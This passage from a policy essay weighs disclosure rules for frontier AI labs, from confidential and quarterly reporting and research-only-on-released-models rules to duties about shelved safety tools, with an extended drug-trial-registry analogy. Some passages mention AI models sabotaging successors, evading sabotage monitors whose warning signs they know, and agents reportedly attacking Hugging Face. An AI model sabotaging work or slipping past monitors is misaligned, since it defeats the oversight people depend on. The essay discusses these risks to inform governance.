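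A small agency could read the reports. Suppose five labs each send four regular reports and four extra ones a year, and two specialists spend three weeks on each. The 40 reports would take 240 person-weeks, about a year's work for five or six people. A state could afford that, even at high salaries. The agency would need many more people to run its own tests, and without tests it would have to trust much of what the labs reported. It would also need good security, because its records of every lab's known weaknesses would be valuable to spies and criminals.

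Regulators could hire outside experts to ease the shortage. California recently passed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that check AI models and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that go further, including compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. But auditors come from the same small pool of experts, and a 2026 article in News From The States, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, describes lawmakers as still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

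Even a well-staffed regulator might become too close to the labs. Officials need the companies' help to understand the technology, and *Law Proofing the Future* warns that this help comes mixed with self-interest. The field is also small, so an official who reads a lab's confidential report may later work for that lab. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, and the state gained an expert it needed.

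This is a good reason to have more than one reader. If independent experts also received the reports on risks and mitigations, as Kolt and colleagues propose, a regulator that ignored a serious warning would know that others had seen it. A lack of staff is a weaker reason to reject reporting altogether, because a regulator that receives no reports has little chance to learn to read them.

### What the public would see

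People outside the labs have a stake in internal models even if every public model is safe. Kwon and Casper point out that the decisions a lab makes today about internal use help determine which systems everyone else gets later, and how soon. If the details stay confidential, the public has to trust both the lab that wrote the report and the official who read it.

Charnock and colleagues propose that each lab regularly publish a summary of all its internal use of models. They prefer this to adding a section to each system card because a lab may use a model for research that never leads to a particular release. However, they would let labs decide which details to publish and which to keep confidential until the risks of disclosure are clearer. This is a weak point in the proposal, because a lab can easily persuade itself that an embarrassing fact is also commercially sensitive. It would be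 safer to require labs to answer every question publicly or state a reason for withholding the answer, and to let the regulator overrule them.

Readers can also learn very little from an accurate summary. A lab whose monitor catches 40% of sabotage attempts and a lab whose monitor catches 99% could both truthfully write that they monitor their AI agents. Readers would learn much more if labs published a broad range, such as "above 90%", and this wouldn't show anyone how to evade the monitor.

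It would still be hard to know whether the regulator was doing its job. An official could learn that a lab's monitor missed half of all attempts and do nothing about it, and nobody outside would know to complain. The regulator could publish how many reports it had received, how often it had asked for more evidence, and how often it had made a lab change something. With those figures, the public could better judge the regulator but would still know little about the models.

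## The case for public disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Dean Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. They disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, but agreed that the public knew far too little about what the labs were building. That October they published a joint plan in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* later described a growing coalition for more transparency that included Kokotajlo, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Ball, who by then had a post at the White House.

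The boldest part of the plan covers models still in development. When a lab first sees that a model has a major new ability, it would have to tell the public what the model can do, but could keep the method secret. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement so that the lab stayed anonymous. Labs would also publish the principles they train their models to follow and, with redactions, the safety cases for their internal models. They would publish the safety cases so that scientists and the public could criticise them, but no regulator would have to approve them.

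| What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labs announce major new capabilities when they first see them | No state law requires this, though labs sometimes do it by choice |
| Labs publish the principles they train models to follow | Anthropic and OpenAI already did this in 2024, and the state laws don't require it |
| Labs publish safety cases for internal models | California receives confidential summaries of internal risks, and the public sees a summary of risk assessments only at release |
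| The law protects whistleblowers | California and Illinois have passed protections, but New York's RAISE Act has none of its own |

Lawmakers have mostly taken up the ideas that apply to released models and to employees. California nearly went further, but SB 53's sponsors removed risk assessments of internal models from its public disclosure rules.

The proposal on new capabilities also has a practical weakness, because the lab defines what counts as major in its own safety plan. In 2026, METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have decided whether that was worth announcing.

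### Decisions that affect everyone

Ball and Kokotajlo's main argument is that democracy requires disclosure. The leading labs say that society should set AI policy by democratic deliberation, but people can't deliberate about systems they have never heard of. A badly informed public might support misguided laws, or do nothing when it should act. In the worst case, a company could build a system that could change the world, and only its staff and a few senior officials would know. Ball and Kokotajlo call this "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government."

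The argument also counts against confidential reporting, which informs only a lab's staff and a few officials. The federal government's secretive testing framework already works in much the same way. Democracies keep some secrets from voters, such as those about intelligence work, but they rely on elected committees to oversee them. California's confidential summaries go to an emergency agency instead, so most legislators know no more about internal models than their constituents do.

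METR also argues that a lab that develops a dangerous model in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent, so it owes them at least an account of how it is protecting them. This is a good reason to publish risks and safeguards, but it doesn't entitle anyone to the technical details. METR accepts that openness can reduce security and that responsible disclosure isn't always immediate. Dario Amodei also accepts part of the democratic argument. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wrote in June 2026 that public concern about AI is justified and that transparency about real risks is a form of democratic accountability.

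Legislators would also write better laws if they had better information. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that published safety frameworks and system cards could help them decide whether more regulation is needed. People who think the risks are exaggerated have a reason to support disclosure, since the evidence might prove them right.

Labs can use announcements about dangerous capabilities as advertising. A company that says its new model is too powerful to release is also telling investors that it is ahead of its competitors. A lab's statement that a model has reached a capability threshold is therefore weak evidence without the test results.

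### What outside experts can check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most of the labs' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, so the field's widespread discussion that autumn of how auditors could verify them was premature. Cotra, who works at METR, wants labs and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

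Scientists outside the labs would suffer from a loss of control over AI like everyone else, but would gain much less from faster progress than a lab's employees would. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would strike a very different balance between safety and speed. Published evidence would also let these scientists judge whether an auditor's investigation was thorough or lenient, which is hard to tell from a verdict alone.

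OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, is a small example of how public disclosure can help. Because the company published the design, two outside researchers could propose a better detector within weeks. But publication doesn't replace access to the systems themselves, because the government testers and METR's David Rein, who got past labs' filters and monitoring, probably couldn't have found most of the flaws by reading a report.

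Even investigators who believe in openness withhold some of their work. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. The prompts and code might have been useful to other scientists, since Alan Chan of GovAI called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino.

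### Safety methods that other labs could use

A method that prevents catastrophes does the most good when every lab has it. Suppose that each of five labs has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that a new monitor would halve the chance at any lab that used it. If accidents at different labs are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

- 9.6% if no lab has the monitor
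- 8.7% if one lab has it
- 4.9% if all five have it

One careful lab can therefore do little on its own to reduce the total risk. The calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well everywhere, which is optimistic, because labs train and run their models differently. Cotra wants labs to describe their methods in enough detail that a rival could reproduce them and test whether they work on its own systems. Researchers at AI companies already read each other's papers, system cards and risk reports for this purpose, but Cotra says these are seldom detailed enough.

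Labs could instead share safety methods privately, as Kolt and colleagues proposed. Cotra says that people have tried this and found it very difficult because of social and legal obstacles to giving a competitor detailed information. If so, labs learn from each other mainly through publication, and a lab that tells only its regulator does little to help the others.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can spread good practice without a law. Other companies can adopt safety innovations once Anthropic has published them, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, which makes those companies more interested in the practices. This may well work for practices that recruits can see, but it can't do much for a tool that a lab has built and shelved, because nobody outside knows to ask for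 it.

### Why release is a poor deadline

Most public disclosure happens when a lab releases a model. The state laws work this way, and so does a framework Anthropic has proposed, in which a company would publish a system card when it deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that this timing is convenient, since labs already test models and write system cards before release, but he argues that release is a bad time to require safety information.

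One problem is that labs are often in a rush to release models, and release is already complicated. If a missing report can delay a launch, managers will press for it to be finished on time, even if it is poor, and safety researchers will waste effort meeting the deadline. The labs' behaviour under voluntary rules supports this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card was ready, and OpenAI did the same with Deep Research.

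A release deadline also misleads people about where the danger is. Greenblatt thinks most of the risk probably comes from models that labs use internally. If all the paperwork is due at release, people may assume that a model is safe until then. Even those who know better may act as if this were true, because their work is organised around the launch.

A lab never has to report on a model it never releases, which is the most obvious gap in disclosure. Greenblatt considers this especially serious if internal models are far ahead of public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. Brinton puts Anthropic's internal lead in 2026 at an average of 5 AECI points, which is closer to three or four months of progress at that rate.

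*Beware delaying public deployment* adds that requirements that apply at release could lead labs to keep models internal for longer, and cites SB 53, RAISE and the EU's AI Act as laws that might do this. Requiring a transparency report probably has only a small effect, because writing one costs little compared with what a lab earns from a leading model. Mandatory safety tests that take months would have a larger effect.

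### Quarterly reports to the public

Greenblatt prefers that labs publish safety information every quarter, though he also considers a deadline some time after each release, such as a month. Either way, a launch wouldn't have to wait for the report.

A lab would have to include an unreleased model in its next quarterly report if the model was more than trivially better than the lab's public models and staff had used it for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden, lawmakers could limit this duty to models above some absolute level of ability, provided they trusted the test for it. They could also let labs wait before publishing. Greenblatt thinks a delay of a few months would be reasonable, as long as AI hasn't begun to advance much faster. The delay would give a lab time to decide what to say and make the report less likely to reveal a coming launch.

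The delay can determine whether the public learns about a model before its release. In the earlier example, a lab gives its staff a model on 11 January 2027 and releases it on 14 June. If staff had used the model for long enough to trigger the duty, a quarterly report with no delay would come out on 31 March, 75 days before release. With a three-month delay, it would come out on 30 June, after the release. The delayed report would still be useful if the lab cancelled the release, because under the state laws the public might never learn about the model.

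Greenblatt argues against requiring a report before internal use begins, because this would make the rush worse and companies would resist revealing unreleased models. The drawback is that staff may use a model for months before anyone outside the company reads about it. Until then, outsiders have to judge the newer model from the last report.

This works only if progress is fairly slow and smooth, and if labs have stronger safety measures than their current models need. Greenblatt says a lab's measures should be good enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, and ideally the next six. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, its models would gain 16 to 18 AECI points in six months, not much less than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Few labs could show convincingly that their current safeguards would contain a model that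 much more capable.

Greenblatt proposes requiring reports more often as progress accelerates. Anthropic would now have to report about every 47 days to cover as much progress as a quarterly report did before October 2025. If the pace of progress doubled again, the interval would be little more than three weeks, and labs would probably be rushing their reports again.

### Allowing research only with released models

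Brinton proposes a stronger rule, under which labs could use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Outsiders would then see each advance before a lab could build on it. He argues that the delay before release also needlessly intensifies the race between labs. In his view, the rule is clear and would let labs keep their revenue, but he doesn't think the rule would slow AI development enough by itself.

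Patel has a similar plan, which amends Amodei's proposed waiting period. A model would have to be in public use for 90 days before the lab could use it to build a successor. Anthropic has agreed to try a shorter wait of 14 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the rest of Amodei's plan, which would require labs to assess the risks whenever they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and to tell the public about serious incidents.

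The table applies these rules to the same example, assuming the lab finishes training on 11 January and releases the model on 14 June under every rule.

| Rule | When the lab could use the model to develop a better one |
|---|---|
| Current state law | 11 January |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Between 12 March and 11 April |
| Brinton's rule | 14 June |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | 12 September |

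In practice, a lab under Brinton's or Patel's rule would try to release the model much sooner. Earlier release is the main benefit of these rules, because millions of users will find things that the lab's tests missed. It is also the main objection to them, because a lab might release a model that should stay internal.

Suppose a lab expects to earn $R$ from selling a model, expects public misuse to cost it $M$, and would gain $V$ by using the model for research. Today it can gain $V$ without releasing the model, so it releases the model only if $M<R$. Under Brinton's rule it can gain $V$ only by releasing the model, so it releases the model whenever $M<R+V$. If $R$, $M$ and $V$ are 2, 3 and 5 billion dollars, the lab keeps the model internal today but would release it under the rule. The pressure to release would be strongest for the models that are best at AI research. The public could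 also lose far more than $M$, which covers only the lab's own losses.

Patel replies that a lab wouldn't have to release a model before it was ready. It could take the time to build filters and monitors, but its research would have to wait. He argues that if the monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch a model sabotaging its successor. AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release* as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

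This argument is strong for models that might pursue their own goals, but weaker for misuse. A model that faithfully does what people ask could be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and very dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom will find ways around the filters. *Beware delaying public deployment* concludes that holding models back probably reduces misuse in the short term, but that the longer-term effect is unclear or even harmful. It adds that rivals could use a released model for their own AI research, and describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of release.

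Patel would let public models refuse to do frontier AI research. This deals with the last problem, but the public would learn less from the rule because its version would lack the ability that matters most for building the next model. The lab would therefore still have to publish test results for the full version. A government could reduce the danger of early release if it had the power to block both public releases and internal uses, which Amodei also proposes.

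Lawmakers would also have to define "released", because a lab could give access to a few dozen partners, as Google first did with Gemini 4 Argon, and start its research the same day. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such a limited release loses most of the benefits of a public one.

### Three duties concerning safety tools

A lab can release every model it has and still say nothing about a safety tool it never used. A law could require the lab to disclose that the tool exists, to explain why it isn't using the tool, or to share how the tool works. These duties have quite different drawbacks, and a law could impose one without the others.

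Requiring labs to disclose that a tool exists is the least burdensome rule. If OpenAI had announced its text watermark and the accuracy figures in 2023, teachers could have asked for the tool and EU legislators could have used the figures. Rivals would have learned little, since Scott Aaronson had already made the basic method public. A registry of safety studies could also show which tools labs had tested and abandoned.

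There are two good objections to this duty. First, an announcement could reveal that a sabotage monitor is switched off, so the lab should at least have time to switch it on before announcing. Second, the public might demand tools that don't work well. Politicians who heard only that OpenAI had built an AI-text detector in 2023 might have pushed schools to use it, although it was unreliable, so labs would have to publish test results with the announcement.

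Requiring labs to explain why they don't use a safety tool would help outsiders work out what could be done about it. If a lab fears that customers would leave for a competitor, a law covering every company might solve the problem. If translating a text removes its watermark, the problem needs more research. Without the lab's reasons, legislators could easily choose the wrong remedy.

If labs had to explain why they left a safety tool unused, they would have a strong incentive to give only their most respectable reasons. OpenAI's public statement in August 2024, for example, left out its survey evidence that a watermark could drive away customers. A written admission that a company left a tool unused to save money would also help anyone suing it after an accident, so its lawyers would make sure the explanation was bland. A duty to explain is also more open to NetChoice's objection about compelled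 speech. It would be better to ask for the test results, the estimated cost and any customer research, and let readers draw their own conclusions about the company's motives.

The duty to share how a tool works has the largest benefit, because other labs could then use the tool, but it also has the largest drawbacks. The copying argument applies, though it is weak if the lab has already shelved the tool. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them speeds up rivals. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, began partly as safety research and became a basic technique for building commercial chatbots.

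The danger of sharing a design depends on whether the tool still works after an adversary has read it. A watermark can still work because its security depends mainly on a secret key, and OpenAI published textGrain's method but kept the keys secret. Many alignment methods probably still work too, since a rival that copies a way of training models to be honest doesn't make the original lab's models less honest. A sabotage monitor that looks for particular warning signs may fail, because a model or an employee who knew the signs could avoid them. The lab could share such a monitor with other labs under an embargo, or publish the general approach and keep the specific signs secret.

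A published description may not be enough for another lab to use a safety tool. That lab might also need the code, the test data and help from the engineers who built it, and a law requiring all of this would take up those engineers' time. A duty to publish the design and answer reasonable questions would take much less time, but smaller labs with few safety engineers would benefit less from it.

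## What drug trial registries show about buried results

Drug companies once chose which trial results to publish, much as AI labs now choose which safety tests to report. US law now requires companies to enter many drug trials in a public registry near the start of the trial and to post the results there, good or bad. The law has made public some results that companies might otherwise have kept private. But about 30% of the trials it very probably covers still have no results in the registry, and as of July 2026 the regulator had not listed any fines.

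### The paroxetine trials

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran several trials of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in children and teenagers. A 2001 psychiatric journal paper on one of them, Study 329, concluded that the drug was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18, as Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) recounts.

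New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud on 2 June 2004. According to CNN/Money (2004), the suit claimed the company had run at least five studies of Paxil in young patients and published only one. Spitzer said the other four failed to show that the drug worked in these patients and pointed to a possible increase in suicidal thoughts and acts. PBS NewsHour's *Paxil Maker Sued for Withholding Negative Studies of Drug* (2004) quotes a 1998 internal document about managing the release of data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact." GSK replied that the document did not reflect its position.

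According to PsychiatryOnline's *Drug Maker Charged With Fraud Over Paxil Marketing* (2004), GSK also said it had given all its paediatric studies to regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. If so, regulators had the results in confidence while doctors who relied on the journals saw only the favourable paper. California's confidential summaries of the risks from internal AI models leave the public in much the same position as those doctors.

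GSK settled with New York that August. Under the agreement, it had until the end of 2005 to post summaries of all trials completed since 27 December 2000, and of any older ones likely to matter to a doctor's judgement (Pink Sheet, *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results*). The summaries let Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) analyse all the company's trials of paroxetine (Paxil), published or not, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, which included unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents.

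Study 329 was published, but it still misled people. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes a later reanalysis by researchers who obtained the original case records for 34% of the 275 participants. They found that the first team had classified some adverse events as "mood lability" that belonged under "suicidality", and concluded that the trial did not show that the drug was effective or safe. The journal that published it attached a formal expression of concern only in 2025. An AI lab could also misclassify events, by mistake or on purpose. If staff log a model's attempts at sabotage as software bugs, the lab's published count of sabotage attempts will be too low even though it matches the logs.

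### What companies have to register

The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, originated in a 1997 law. From 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling participants, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pools 19 studies, estimates that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. That is a large change for a rule with no legal force, though about half of published trials were still unregistered. The rule also couldn't stop a company from burying a trial, because a company that didn't want to publish its results didn't need a journal.

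In 2007, Congress required many trials to be registered and their results reported, and a regulation that took effect on 18 January 2017 clarified and extended these duties. FDA (2024), a letter to campaigners who wanted tougher enforcement, sets out the deadlines. A company or researcher must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Summary results are generally due within a year of the "primary completion date", when the researchers finish collecting data on their main measure. A company can get more time for good cause, or while it is seeking approval for the product.

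The entry lists the trial's purpose, design, locations and eligibility criteria. It also includes the primary outcome, the measure researchers will use to judge whether the treatment worked. For an antidepressant, this might be the change in a patient's score on a depression scale. Without a primary outcome, researchers could try many measures and report whichever looked best. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one measure, its chance of looking effective on at least one of ten independent measures is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

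The 2017 regulation also closed a gap that still exists in AI law. Until then, companies generally had to post results only for products the FDA had approved, so they could abandon a drug without posting how it had failed. They must now post results for unapproved products too, if the trial ended after the regulation took effect. An abandoned drug closely resembles a shelved safety tool. It also resembles an AI model that never leaves the lab, and the American state laws never require a public report on such a model.

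Many studies remain exempt, including phase 1 trials, which are small early tests of a drug in people, and feasibility studies of medical devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024 and that the law did not cover most of them.

### What happened to unfavourable trials

The best-known evidence on buried drug results comes from a 2008 study by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues. Companies must tell the FDA in advance about any trial they intend to use to win approval, so the agency's files also contain the trials that failed. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* describes how Turner's team took all the placebo-controlled trials in those files for 12 approved antidepressants, then searched the medical literature and contacted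 the companies to find out which had been published. The 74 trials included more than 12,000 patients. The figures below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

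A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 successes (94%), but the FDA's files showed 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Every fluoxetine trial was published, but two thirds of the bupropion trials were not.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but that 23 of these appeared in papers that combined several trials. The combined papers were little help to readers, because only 5% of them reached a negative conclusion. For most of the trials that appeared only in such papers, nobody could find a separate result on whether the drug beat a placebo. A lab that had tested five monitors could similarly conceal that one of them didn't work at all by publishing only their average performance.

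Nearly all of this happened while a competent regulator held the full results. Turner's team used the FDA's files to measure the problem years later, but the files did not prevent it. This is the clearest evidence from medicine against relying on confidential reports alone.

### Whether registration made a difference

After the 2007 law, unfavourable results were much more likely to be made public, at least for drugs that reached the market. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials that were subject to the law with trials that were not, all of them supporting approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs from 2005 to 2014.

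| | Before the law applied | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 |
| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results in the registry | 10% | 100% |
| Trials without a positive result | 29 | 6 |
| Of these, unpublished | 10 | 0 |
| Of these, published misleadingly | 7 | 1 |

Six unfavourable trials is a small sample, but if the earlier rate of 17 in 29 had continued, there would have been only about a 5% chance that one or none of the six would be unpublished or misleadingly reported. A bigger limitation is that the FDA had examined and approved all these drugs, so the comparison doesn't show how companies treat trials of drugs they have abandoned, the cases most like shelved safety tools.

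Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a larger change. They looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had.

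Buried trials probably don't explain the drop, because Kaplan and Irvin deliberately chose large trials, nearly all of which get published. They suspect that researchers had previously picked the most flattering measure. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so nearly half could have claimed success if researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one. That is not far below the earlier rate. Other research confirms that this happens. Among 105 antidepressant trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* found ten negative trials that became positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main measure for another.

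But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share of trials using placebos barely changed. They couldn't rule out others, such as better ordinary care for heart patients, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, or the institute's greater involvement in running the trials. They say their study doesn't show that registration caused the drop.

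The timing of the registrations is a further weakness. Kaplan and Irvin count a trial as registered if its researchers registered it before publication. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so their researchers can't have registered at the outset. Some may have chosen their main measure honestly years earlier, for reasons unrelated to ClinicalTrials.gov. The fall from 57% to 8% fits the theory that registration stops researchers from picking measures after seeing their results, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

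Registration doesn't stop researchers from reporting a trial differently in the registry and in a journal. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, checked late-stage trials published in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article in 74% of them. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial, but outsiders could find them because both versions were public.

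### Compliance and enforcement

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the reporting rules had no results in the registry. On 30 March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, thought this might be true of a few, but in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion about who must report, or sponsors that no longer exist.

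How much unreported trials distort the evidence depends on which trials are missing. Suppose that half of 100 trials have favourable results and 30 of them are never reported. If the missing trials are a random selection, about half of the results that doctors see will be favourable, which is accurate. If all 30 are unfavourable, doctors will see 50 favourable results out of 70, or 71%. The FDA's figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

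The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*), so a company a year late with one trial could owe $3.65 million. In practice, the risk of a fine is tiny. Wicks and Clissold report that the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013, or about 18 a year, and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the agency's own list (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov*) showed no fine against any of the eight recipients. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

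The FDA explained its caution in the 2024 letter. To impose a fine, it has to prove the violation, and the company can ask for a hearing before a judge and then appeal twice. The agency also can't easily tell who is breaking the law, because no software can reliably identify which trials the rules cover. Staff have to check by hand, using confidential documents. The FDA refused the campaigners' request to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year. But the letters it does send seem to work, since all five cases in which it had sent a formal notice by December 2023 ended without a fine being needed.

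A weakly enforced law also seems to be better than none. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Five years after completion, 19% had not produced results in any form, including conference posters. Researchers had posted results in the registry for 46% of the trials, compared with 77% in earlier research on trials covered by a legal mandate. The law may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups differ in other ways, and a company testing a new drug is more likely than a university doctor to employ someone to file reports.

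Companies comply more often when the duty is tied to a particular approval. The FDA sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies. In July 2026 RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and had published the great majority of the results.

Outsiders can help enforce reporting rules if the registry is public. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials by name and ranks their sponsors, because the FDA doesn't track compliance publicly. This works only because sponsors have to register trials long before the results are due. Nobody could build a similar site for AI safety tests under current American law, because if a lab tests a tool and says nothing, no public entry shows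 that a result is missing.

The European Medicines Agency has also begun enforcing its rules on disclosing trial results, at a speed that surprised advocacy groups, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

### A registry entry for a watermark

If AI followed the medical model, a lab would register a safety tool before the tool's main test and post the result by a fixed date, whether or not the lab used the tool. Here is an entry that OpenAI might have filed for its text watermark. The dates, sample sizes and measures are invented, but the reasons for not using the tool come from OpenAI's surveys and its public statement of August 2024.

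| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Study | Test of a text watermark for ChatGPT |
| Registered | 1 March 2023 |
| Method | A secret key influences the choice of words, and a detector with the key scores each passage |
| Test material | 10,000 marked passages and 10,000 passages by human writers, a quarter of them writing in a second language |
| Main measure | Share of marked 400-token passages that the detector finds when set to flag at most 0.1% of human ones |
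| Other measures | The same share for 200 tokens, after changes to 25% of the words, and after translation; false alarms for second-language writers |
| End of test | 1 August 2023 |
| Results due | 30 October 2023 |
| Status | Working, not in use |
| Reason for non-use | Translation removes the mark; second-language writers could face stigma; nearly 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if a rival had no watermark |
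| Next update | 1 August 2024, or on first use if earlier |

An entry like this would have shown what the "99.9%" in OpenAI's internal documents measured, and on how much text. If a detector raises no false alarms in 300 human passages, the lab can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 passages without a false alarm.

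Results are due after 90 days here because medicine's one-year deadline would be too slow. Under that deadline, OpenAI's results would not have been due until August 2024, the month of the leak and eight months after EU legislators settled the AI Act's terms. The public registration would have been useful even earlier, because teachers and legislators would have known from March 2023 that a serious test was under way and could have asked how it went.

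Medical registries mainly record studies, and Kaplan and Irvin's list of required items doesn't include a company's reason for not selling a drug. A safety tool can pass its test and still go unused, so a registry for these tools should require companies to explain why they aren't using one and to provide evidence, such as a customer survey or a cost estimate.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests for dangerous abilities, with outside experts checking the justifications. These include the assumptions that the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones and that the testers drew out everything the model can do. Their proposal doesn't involve a registry, but a registry entry would be a convenient place to state these assumptions. For a sabotage monitor, the lab would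 have to explain why it thinks the staged sabotage in its test resembles what a model would really attempt. Barnett and Thiergart would also have regulators halt development if a lab couldn't justify its assumptions, but a registry could work without that power.

Advance registration is harder to defend for capabilities. If a lab registered a test of a new model's skill at cyberattacks, rivals would learn that the model exists, perhaps months before release. The lab could instead file the entry with a regulator, which would record the date and publish the entry later. The most valuable detail to fix in advance would be the score at which the lab will treat the model as dangerous. That would reduce doubt about whether a model has crossed a lab's warning threshold, such as the doubt over Anthropic's July models.

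### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a study. A drug trial clearly starts on the day the first participant enrols. A safety researcher might try 50 versions of a monitor in a week and change the plan after each one. Registering all 50 would be absurd, but registering only the version that happened to look good would be misleading.

Medicine exempts early exploration and requires registration for the later trials that settle whether a treatment works. A lab could likewise explore freely, then register one final test on data it hadn't used before. But the lab could avoid registration by calling any test exploratory. A successful test is a reasonable trigger for reporting a shelved tool, but it can't trigger registration, which has to happen before anyone knows the result.

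A better trigger would copy the journal editors' bargain. A lab could cite a test as evidence of safety, in a system card or a report to a regulator, only if it had registered the test beforehand. Labs want credit for their safety work, so most would probably comply, and regulators wouldn't have to define what counts as a study. Like the editors' rule, though, this one wouldn't affect tools that a lab meant to shelve. For those, the law could require registration once a lab spends a lot of money on a tool or asks customers about it. OpenAI surveyed users about its watermark in April 2023, so it would have had to register by then.

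The second weakness is that AI labs don't need a licence. A drug company can't sell a new medicine without running trials, so it has to find out whether the medicine works even if it fears the answer. An AI lab can choose not to run the test. Licensing is also why the FDA has files on failed trials, whereas nobody holds comparable files on AI labs' safety tests. The EU comes closest, because companies that follow its Code of Practice have to give the AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to a released model's risks. The AI Office could compare those with the results in published system cards and count what is missing, as Turner's team did for antidepressants. The comparison would reveal nothing about unused tools, but it would be the first good measure of how selectively labs publish.

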